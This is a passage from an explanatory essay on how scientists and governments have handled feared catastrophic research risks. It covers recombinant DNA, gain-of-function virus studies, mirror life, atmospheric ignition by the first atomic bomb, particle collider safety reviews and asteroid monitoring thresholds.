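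About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the moratorium. They could not measure the hazard, so they ranked experiments by a rough estimate of it and matched each rank to a level of containment. Containment included physical measures, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, which meant using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The participants recommended stricter containment for DNA from warm-blooded animals than for DNA from most simpler organisms, because it was more likely to carry viruses that infect people. They let most research resume on these terms, but advised against experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxin genes.

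In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines. A laboratory that broke them could lose its NIH money, so the guidelines were compulsory for most university biologists but voluntary for companies.

### Cambridge and Congress

On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the research. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*. The city set up a review board of residents, most of them not scientists, and threatened to ban the research completely if the board could not agree on rules that satisfied the city council. The board met in public twice a week through the autumn, heard Harvard and MIT researchers explain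 their plans, and held debates between supporters of competing safety rules.

The ordinance that followed in February 1977 went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. Because it was a law, it also bound private laboratories. Residents drew up local rules in several other university towns, including Ann Arbor and Princeton. Issues in Science and Technology credits the process with building the trust that let Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry. Harvard and MIT probably contributed more to the industry's growth there, but the ordinance clearly didn't prevent it.

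Congress came close to doing the same for the whole country. Members introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977. One, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a national commission to regulate the research, and another, from Representative Paul Rogers, would have extended federal standards to private laboratories. Biologists lobbied hard against the stricter proposals. They also had new evidence, some of which Kennedy cited in September when he withdrew his support for his own bill. None of the bills passed. Britain made notifying the authorities of such experiments a legal duty in 1978, so American reliance on guidelines was a political choice.

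### Why the rules relaxed

The new evidence came from several sources. Infectious disease specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that scientists were unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ by accident. The geneticist Stanley Cohen reported that bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own without a scientist's help, which suggested that similar combinations had long been occurring in nature. NIH researchers then tested the danger directly by giving mice bacteria that contained the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice almost never became infected.

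Some participants in the Falmouth meeting complained that the published summary overstated their agreement, because the meeting had not settled whether the inserted DNA might pass to hardier wild bacteria. But years of work in many laboratories had produced no known illness from recombinant DNA. NIH began to loosen the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

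Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks" but had no data at the time, so caution was sensible. The containment rules let biologists collect the missing data while limiting the damage if the fears were right. Because the rules were guidelines, NIH could revise them without asking Congress to repeal a law.

### Scientists as judges of their own work

Critics accept that the outcome was good but object to how the scientists reached it. The organisers of Asilomar asked how to do the research safely, and left out biological weapons, genetically altering people and the question of who should decide. Nearly everyone with a say was a life scientist, and many wanted to do the experiments under discussion. Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, and that they were "making public policy in private". NIH then had to police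 research it was also meant to promote.

Experts had to be involved, since few other people understood the hazard. But they were better qualified to judge how likely a leak was than how much risk people living nearby should bear, and residents of Cambridge insisted on a say in that decision. An article in Issues in Science and Technology argues that researchers' voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever, been enough by themselves.

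Asilomar is also weaker evidence for self-regulation than its reputation suggests. In 2015 Berg recalled that the committee's members had privately thought the experiments "probably had little or no risk", though nobody could say the risk was zero. His memory of those doubts may have shifted over forty years, but if he was right, the scientists accepted a short delay to work they expected to resume. That is little evidence of whether researchers would give up a line of work for good.

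### Bird flu and the funding pause

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. The teams wanted to learn whether the virus could start a pandemic.

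The public argument began only after the experiments were finished, when the teams tried to publish. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked them to leave out the methods, then reversed itself three months later. Flu researchers meanwhile agreed to a voluntary 60-day halt, which they extended to about a year. The Dutch government went further and told Fouchier he needed an export licence to send his paper to a journal. In 2012 the US government adopted its first oversight policy for such research, based on a list of dangerous agents and types of experiment.

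The US government responded more strongly after accidents unrelated to these experiments. In the summer of 2014, its laboratories disclosed that they had mishandled anthrax, sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the White House paused new funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, known as gain-of-function research. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals before they received funding.

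Reason (2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The magazine also accuses NIH of funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan during the pause and afterwards, without the panel's review. NIH officials maintained that the work fell outside the official definition. Whoever was right, the rule relied on the funder to recognise dangerous projects among its own grants.

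### How far apart were the estimates?

During the pause, scientists published estimates of how likely such work was to cause a pandemic by accident. In 2014, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a physician, put the chance at 0.01 to 0.1 percent for each year that one laboratory did the work. US records for high-containment laboratories implied that each laboratory had about a 0.2 percent chance per year of a worker becoming infected. They multiplied this by a 5 to 60 percent chance that the infection would spread widely. Accounting for how many people a pandemic might kill, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each laboratory-year.

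Fouchier replied in 2015 that the average laboratory was the wrong comparison. His own laboratory had extra barriers, vaccinated staff, and plans to treat and isolate anyone exposed. Taking these precautions into account, he calculated that his work would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

The accident record could not show which side's estimate was closer to the truth. If the highest estimate, 0.1 percent, were correct, ten laboratories working for ten years would still have about a 90 percent chance of causing no pandemic. On Fouchier's figure, the chance would be practically 100 percent. A decade without a pandemic would therefore be almost no help in choosing between the estimates, and nobody would want the accidents that would provide better data. Both sides had to rely on evidence from other laboratories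 or on engineering assumptions, and they argued about whether it applied. When the government commissioned its own analysis from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, the analysts mostly compared the risks of different experiments, because data on human error in laboratories was too poor to support absolute figures.

The H1N1 flu that spread around the world in 1977 is one possible precedent. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950, so many virologists suspect that a laboratory or a vaccine trial released it. But it doesn't resolve the dispute either, because the virus was an old natural strain and its source remains unproven.

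The benefits were just as hard to estimate. Supporters said the research might lead to a vaccine before a natural pandemic began, and opponents said researchers could learn much the same from safer methods. Pielke, a policy scholar, sees no empirical basis for reconciling the two sides, and thinks unstated interests, such as careers and national security, influence their positions instead. One of his proposals is to make the host institution insure the work, perhaps for the first $500 billion of damage. An insurer would then have to estimate the risk with its own money at stake, though it might refuse to offer cover.

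Officials therefore faced the hard case described in the discussion of probability, in which credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for acting. Almost any benefit would justify the work if Fouchier's figure is right, but very few benefits could if the other figure is.

### A ban on funding

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, to take effect a year later. On May 5, 2025, the day before that date, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to replace it and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research until they did. The replacement took more than a year. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety practitioners saw the 2024 policy, describe it as quickly rescinded.

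The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy drops the old list of agents and bars federal agencies from funding any project that meets two conditions. The project must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, and it must be one that could have "significant negative societal consequences". If a project only might lead to such an outcome, an independent review body has to examine it first.

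The threshold of harm is well below catastrophe, since a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system would count. The standard of evidence is also fairly low. A project has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome only if relevant experts would generally expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This sensibly excludes remote possibilities and pure speculation, but it depends on agreement among the experts whose estimates about accidents differed by a factor of millions.

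The penalties are financial. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and up to five years of future ones. Laboratories without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new statute. Purely computational work remains allowed unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, although the White House will convene a group to monitor developments involving both AI and biology.

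Critics fault the policy as both too loose and too strict. Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, told the journal Science that its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks officials meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. Allen Segal, strategy chief of the American Society for Microbiology, told CIDRAP News that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work that helps detect and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). This is a version of the objection that precautions carry risks too.

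The change rests on a disputed reading of one event, not on new data about laboratory accidents. According to The Standard's *US curbs virus research Trump blamed for Covid pandemic* (2026), the Trump administration says that such research caused the Covid-19 pandemic through a leak in China. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about that. A confirmed leak would be strong evidence that the higher estimates were nearer the truth. Relying on a disputed reading also makes the policy easy to reverse, because a later administration that reads the event differently could replace it as quickly as the current one replaced its predecessor's policy.

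In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also proposed to replace the older recombinant DNA rules with a policy on all biohazards in biomedical laboratories, including natural germs, and to cut paperwork for low-risk work. The policy would still be a condition of funding, as the rules have been for fifty years, but it would cover privately funded experiments at any institution that takes NIH money.

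### An organism nobody has made

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things use almost only left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would reverse all of them. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution cannot produce one, because it works in small steps and could not reverse every molecule at once. Mirror life will therefore exist only if someone builds it. Individual mirror molecules already exist and may make longer-lasting medicines, and almost nobody is worried about them.

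For a while, the idea of making mirror bacteria attracted research money. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a February 2019 workshop where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for daring projects that the US National Science Foundation might fund. They settled on mirror bacteria as a strong candidate, and that year the foundation gave a team several million dollars to work towards mirror cells. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose biosecurity staff had wondered about the danger, also began funding the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt in 2019 to study biosecurity questions, including mirror life.

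In December 2024, 38 researchers published a warning in Science, along with a long technical report. They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". The signatories included two Nobel laureates and, as Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes, recipients of the 2019 grant. Two researchers who had worked on mirror cells explain in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had looked forward to the field's success, but changed their minds when they learned how deadly mirror bacteria might be in the wild. Unlike the Asilomar group, these scientists were giving up a goal of their own.

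The warning is that immune systems might miss a mirror bacterium or respond too weakly, because they recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, many predators could not digest it, and most antibiotics would fail because they too depend on molecular shape. It might then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water like an invasive species. New drugs and vaccines might protect some people, but WHO thinks protecting every vulnerable species would probably be impossible. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and co-author of the warning, says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that none of the authors could think of a countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere.

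### The scientific dissent

Some of these steps are much more certain than others. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, another signatory, tells Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he is completely sure mirror bacteria would resist ordinary bacterial viruses, because their shapes do not match. He predicts that the bacteria would also escape immune surveillance "completely or almost completely". It is less certain that they could thrive in the wild, because much of the food there would have the wrong handedness for them.

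Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, disputes this step of the argument. He expects mirror bacteria to be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and to survive poorly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning had considered this objection, and that they think freedom from predators might let the bacteria multiply even where usable nutrients are scarce. Both positions are predictions, since nobody has observed mirror bacteria in an ecosystem.

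The US National Academies held a two-day workshop on the question in September 2025, at the request of a fund that the warning's authors had helped to set up. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026) records the views of individual speakers, who did not try to reach a consensus. Several said that significant evidence was missing on how quickly an immune system would respond, whether wild predators would adapt, and whether natural barriers would stop anyone from making a self-copying mirror cell. One thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk.

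People disagree less about policy than about the science. At the same workshop, Ellington, a prominent doubter, suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, and some of the people raising the alarm had also proposed stopping there. A ribosome is the machine that makes a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could be a route to a system that copies itself. Others replied to Ellington that large technical hurdles might remain even then.

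Restraint on mirror bacteria is easier to agree on because it means giving up little. The main practical use proposed for them is making mirror molecules, and WHO expects that chemists could make enough of those without the bacteria. Mirror life therefore comes unusually close to meeting Rawls's conditions for planning around the worst case. Ellington disputes only whether it meets the condition that Gardiner added, that the worst outcome be realistic.

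### From warning to rule

Discussion moved quickly after the warning. Scientists and officials met in Paris in June 2025, with further meetings planned in Manchester and Singapore. The Debrief reports a consensus from Paris that self-regulation would not be enough. Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a rare chance to prevent a global threat, because no country had the technology and its benefits looked slight. WHO published its advice in February 2026. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for international guardrails well before anyone can build a mirror organism. At a Geneva panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the adviser Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines rather than sweeping frameworks that try to anticipate every danger.

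The first US restriction on mirror organisms is a footnote in the July 2026 policy on dangerous research, which includes the "creation of mirror organisms" in the policy's ban. The policy treats them as a more harmful form of a biological agent, so a funding rule written mainly for viruses now applies to them too, with the same gap for privately funded research.

That gap may matter more for mirror life. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual approach of watching, learning and then tightening the rules offers little protection. They expect few reliable warning signs, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, and to start now on laws and treaties,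 which take years. They treat the experts' fear as sufficient reason to plan, so they offer no new evidence that it is correct.

No one is known to be close to creating mirror life. WHO estimates that the capacity to do so is at least a decade away, and other estimates run to about three decades. The geneticist George Church is more worried, and says in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work. Those who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, though Kalra and colleagues note that some laboratories have named a mirror cell as a goal. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the wide agreement against making it would suggest.

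### What could change each rule?

| | Recombinant DNA | Dangerous pathogen research | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted action | Researchers' worry about a planned experiment | Finished experiments, laboratory accidents, then the dispute over Covid-19 | A theoretical risk assessment |
| Who decided | Scientists, then NIH and some cities | The White House and funding agencies | Scientists so far, with a US funding ban since 2026 |
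| Evidence of harm | None at first, then reassuring tests | Accidents elsewhere, and estimates millions of times apart | None possible from the organism itself |
| Main rule | Containment as a condition of grants | Pause, review, then a funding ban | Voluntary restraint and a funding ban |

Biologists could test whether recombinant DNA was as dangerous as feared because they could do less dangerous versions of the experiments under containment, and one escaped bacterium would probably not have been a catastrophe. The rules on pathogen research have changed repeatedly without a comparable test, so they have followed politics and the news more than evidence about risk.

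The only experiment that would settle whether mirror life is dangerous is creating it, which the signatories of the 2024 warning want to prevent. Safer research could answer part of the question. Speakers at the National Academies workshop suggested exposing animals or lab-grown tissue to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, to see how strongly the immune system reacts. A strong reaction would weaken the case for a ban. The warning allows for such evidence but leaves the burden of proof with anyone who wants to go ahead.

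Creating a mirror organism would currently take large investments and major technical advances. Few organisations could pay for the work, so a funding ban is more effective than it would be against cheap research. The ban will become less effective as costs fall, and it will not stop private laboratories that can fund the work themselves.

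## When have scientists judged that a feared catastrophe needed no regulation?

Scientists cannot safely test an experiment by running it if the feared result would destroy the Earth. Physicists faced this problem with the first atomic bomb and again with particle colliders. Both times they concluded from theory and existing evidence that the danger was too remote to need special rules, and they went ahead.

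### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, which can fuse at high enough temperatures. If each reaction heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, fusion would spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss the idea with his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men decided that they needed more experiments to rule out such a chain reaction.

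In an interview with Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, recalled doing his own calculation and finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely". But when the army tested the first bomb in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in a secret report the following year. It compares the energy that fusion would produce with the energy the hot air would lose:

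1. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments fly apart with up to 17.7 million electronvolts of energy.
2. The fragments heat the nuclei around them, which in turn heat the electrons in the air.
3. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.
4. The fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

The three men had no measurements of the fusion rate, so they assumed one that was probably much too high. Even at that rate, the energy lost exceeded the energy gained at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but reaching the dangerous temperatures would have required bombs far larger than any then planned. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found it less likely than the three men had assumed.

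The report ended less confidently, acknowledging a "distant" chance that the atmosphere could burn in some more complicated way. It called further work "highly desirable" because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The Cambridge physicist Kent notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the report gave no probability of disaster.

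No probability appeared until 1959, when the writer Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe replied in 1976 that Buck had misunderstood and that ignition was "simply impossible". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected her, but such a figure could not have come from anything in the 1946 report. AI Impacts calculates that, given the world population at the time, a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

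A small number of scientists and officials made the decision in secret, without public input. Wiescher and Langanke date the report's declassification to 1979, long after much larger explosions had failed to ignite the atmosphere. Bethe appears to have been right about the physics, but for more than thirty years outsiders could not check the official argument.

### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

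In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. After newspapers reported that it might destroy the planet, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), examined three dangers. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, later examined the same three for the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

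| Feared event | How it could destroy the Earth | Why theorists doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| A strangelet, a lump of matter rich in "strange" quarks, forms | A negatively charged one could attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing | Small strangelets are probably unstable, and stable ones are probably positively charged and harmless |
| Vacuum decay | If empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, a collision might start a bubble of lower-energy space that expands at the speed of light | It probably needs much more concentrated energy than RHIC provides |
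| A microscopic black hole forms | It could swallow the matter around it | Gravity between particles is far too weak, unless space has extra dimensions |

Quarks are the particles that make up protons and neutrons. Ordinary matter contains two kinds, and strange matter would contain a third. A strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it lasted long enough, the collider could make them, and they were negatively charged. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. Strangelets would be cold and dense, and the collisions are extremely hot, so physicists compared making one to producing an ice cube in a furnace.

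### The cosmic-ray argument

Since the theory might be wrong, the physicists also looked for places where nature had already done the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon and stars for billions of years. For strangelets, the argument runs as follows:

1. RHIC would produce about 200 billion gold collisions in ten years.
2. The Moon has no atmosphere, so iron nuclei in cosmic rays strike iron in its surface directly. This has happened about 2 × 10²² times at RHIC's energies, or 100 billion times for every collision planned at RHIC.
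3. The Moon has not turned into strange matter.
4. If the two kinds of collision are equally dangerous, the chance of a disaster at RHIC is therefore at most around one in 100 billion.

The comparison in the last step is the weak point, because gold nuclei are larger than iron nuclei and the collision products move at different speeds. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris flies forward at high speed, and the lunar soil might break up a fast strangelet before it could do any harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave a strangelet almost at rest.

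*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) tried to avoid this problem by studying cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of those collisions would leave slow strangelets, which would end up in newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so the paper put the chance of disaster below 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years of operation. But this test would miss a strangelet that decayed before reaching a star, and such a strangelet might still last long enough to be dangerous on Earth. The revised Brookhaven limits, based on the Moon's survival, ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 2 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions.

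Vacuum decay is easier to rule out this way because a bubble would expand regardless of the speed of the collision that made it. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable iron collisions had already happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us.

### CERN changes its argument

The argument that black holes from colliders posed no danger changed several times. The Brookhaven physicists had called the necessary energies "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Then in 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC, already under construction, might produce black holes if space had extra dimensions. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that a 2003 CERN report said any such black holes would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process that physicists widely accepted but had never observed.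 Johnson adds that a pioneer of the theory questioned it the next year, and that CERN commissioned a new analysis.

The result was a paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, on which Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, based much of their case. Their argument had several layers, so that if one failed, another might still hold:

- **The black holes should decay.** Even without Hawking radiation, quantum theory implies that a black hole made from colliding particles can turn back into such particles.
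- **If they don't decay, most should carry an electric charge.** The Earth would then have stopped any that cosmic rays produced. Cosmic rays have already made the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes' worth of collisions here, without visible harm.
- **If they are stable and neutral, denser stars provide the test.** A fast neutral black hole might pass straight through the Earth, but not through a white dwarf or neutron star, the very dense remains of dead stars. Black holes that grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed such stars long ago, yet astronomers still see old ones. Slower-growing black holes would leave the Earth intact for billions of years.

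The review also used results from RHIC. Those results matched a model in which particles emerge as if from a very hot furnace, which implied that strangelets were even less likely at the LHC.

The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that a black-hole disaster was still possible, and Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of his points. Johnson suggests that the repeated changes of argument could be a sign that CERN's physicists started from the conclusion. John Ellis, one of the 2008 reviewers, told Physics World in 2010 that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion". He explained that every new speculation can be answered with the same cosmic-ray argument. That is a fair defence of his confidence, but the simple version of the argument had not covered slow, neutral black holes, and finding out whether it could took extra work.

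### Kent's objection: small numbers times everyone

Kent argued that the published limits were not small for a catastrophe of this size. A chance of 2 in 100 million, multiplied by the six billion people then alive, gives 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would approve the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people, so a limit this high could not by itself show that RHIC was safe. The most cautious Brookhaven limit allowed tens of thousands of expected deaths.

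Kent also found plain mistakes. Dar and colleagues had written that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their limit on the risk covered only ten years, and over 500 million years the same limit would permit the near-certain destruction of the Earth. The first Brookhaven version had described a limit of 1 in 5,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". The version revised after Kent's criticism omitted the phrase and said it was not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Kent believed that the US government had approved the experiments on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to renew the approval.

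To estimate how small a risk limit would be enough, Kent started from British rules on nuclear waste, which were meant to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million per year. Scaling this limit up to everyone on Earth gives about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year, and a much lower limit if future generations count.

Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the upper limit on the risk by the world's population. That is a poor answer, because the calculation is ordinary expected value. Jaffe and colleagues gave a better answer, which was that their limits showed only how much risk the astronomical evidence could rule out, and that they relied mainly on theory to show that the real risk was far lower. Imagining a strangelet that leaves no trace on the Moon weakens the limit but gives no reason to think that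 RHIC could make one. Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero and that the theoretical case was defensible, but he objected that the laboratories had told the public the limits were reassuring by themselves.

Others proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent rejected this, arguing that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. He was less certain about the objection that he had ignored the benefits of research. He granted that those benefits might justify some risk, but only if the laboratories admitted they were taking one.

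### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a more general problem. A calculated risk applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying those two chances gives a one-in-a-million risk from error alone, so the total risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

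Physicists sometimes make serious errors. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The cosmic-ray argument was also flawed. In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that any observers would find that their own planet had survived, even in a very dangerous universe. They corrected the argument with a model of when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

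The formula's weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is very hard to estimate. If that chance is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total risk stays at about one in a billion. Whether strangelets exist does not depend on whether a safety report contains a mistake, and the conclusion still held after Tegmark and Bostrom's correction. But Ord and colleagues are right that someone has to argue for a low figure. They also praise the layered structure of the LHC analysis, since a disaster would require several different arguments to fail together. They still thought the 2008 review should not be final, and wanted experts from outside physics to take part.

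### The courts avoid the question

In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it (*Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*). The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, found that no lawsuit against the collider had produced a ruling on whether it was safe. As an intergovernmental organisation, CERN also has immunity from legal process in Switzerland and France, where the collider is.

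American judges can stop dangerous activities. In a 1946 case about coal mining beneath a railway, an appeals court said it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But a judge who considered the merits of the LHC case would have struggled to find a neutral expert, because half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN, according to CERN. Johnson suggests that judges could instead examine how the safety work was done, looking for weak theory, careless work and bias. The European judges in the Pfizer case took a similar approach, reviewing the quality of the evidence without trying to settle the science.

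### What allowed physicists to dismiss the danger

The physicists had advantages that regulators of other hazards often lack. For atmospheric ignition, they understood the mechanism well enough to compare the energy gained with the energy lost, and could use assumptions that deliberately overstated the danger. They were less sure of the physics of colliders, but they had a natural experiment because cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years. There is no comparable natural experiment for mirror bacteria or advanced AI.

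The collider physicists also published their arguments, so outsiders could check them. This mattered because the official reviewers were not fully independent. Brookhaven's director chose its committee. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked in its theory division, and one of those four, Mangano, had co-written the analysis the review relied on. His co-author, Giddings, had already arranged a visiting position at CERN.

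Many of the important corrections came from people outside those committees, including Kent, although CERN had helped to fund his work. The critics found faulty reasoning and exaggerated claims of safety, but no evidence that the colliders were dangerous. Kent wanted governments to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone built the next such machine, and people with no stake in the experiment to debate whether it met that level. Ord and colleagues suggested appointing a second team to argue that the experiment was dangerous, so that criticism would not depend on volunteers.

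## How do monitoring bodies decide when to raise the alarm?

Physicists could assess the danger from a collider once, before anyone switched it on, but asteroids, epidemics and climate change need monitoring bodies, which keep collecting evidence on a hazard and report it to people who can act. A body that raises the alarm early will often be wrong, and people may ignore it the next time, but one that waits may leave no time to respond. Governments have agreed on numerical thresholds for raising the alarm about asteroids and a set of questions for epidemics. For climate change they have no alarm and instead ask scientists to summarise the research.

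### Searching for asteroids

In 1998 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years. NASA did so, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*. In the U.S. Code's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey*, Congress then set a harder goal of finding 90 percent of objects at least 140 metres across within 15 years of December 30, 2005.

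NASA missed that deadline. After 20 years astronomers had found only 44 percent of the estimated total (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*). Amy Mainzer told Congress that nobody had yet deployed telescopes sensitive enough to spot these objects while they are faint and far away (*Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer*, 2025). She leads NEO Surveyor, the space telescope meant to do this. Funding constraints forced NASA to replan it, which raised its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and moved its launch from 2026 to 2028 (NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy*, 2025). The telescope will then need 10 to 12 years to finish the search, so NASA may reach the goal almost two decades late.

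Astronomers now know of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids. The European Space Agency (ESA) NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) lists 2,221 objects that could hit Earth, though the chance is nearly always tiny. An alarm for each would be useless, so astronomers need a way to pick out the few that matter.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

The Torino scale rates each object from 0 to 10 by combining its chance of hitting Earth with the damage it could do. Objects reach level 1 two or three times a year and usually drop back to 0 after a few more observations. Level 3 means at least a 1 percent chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, and levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen.

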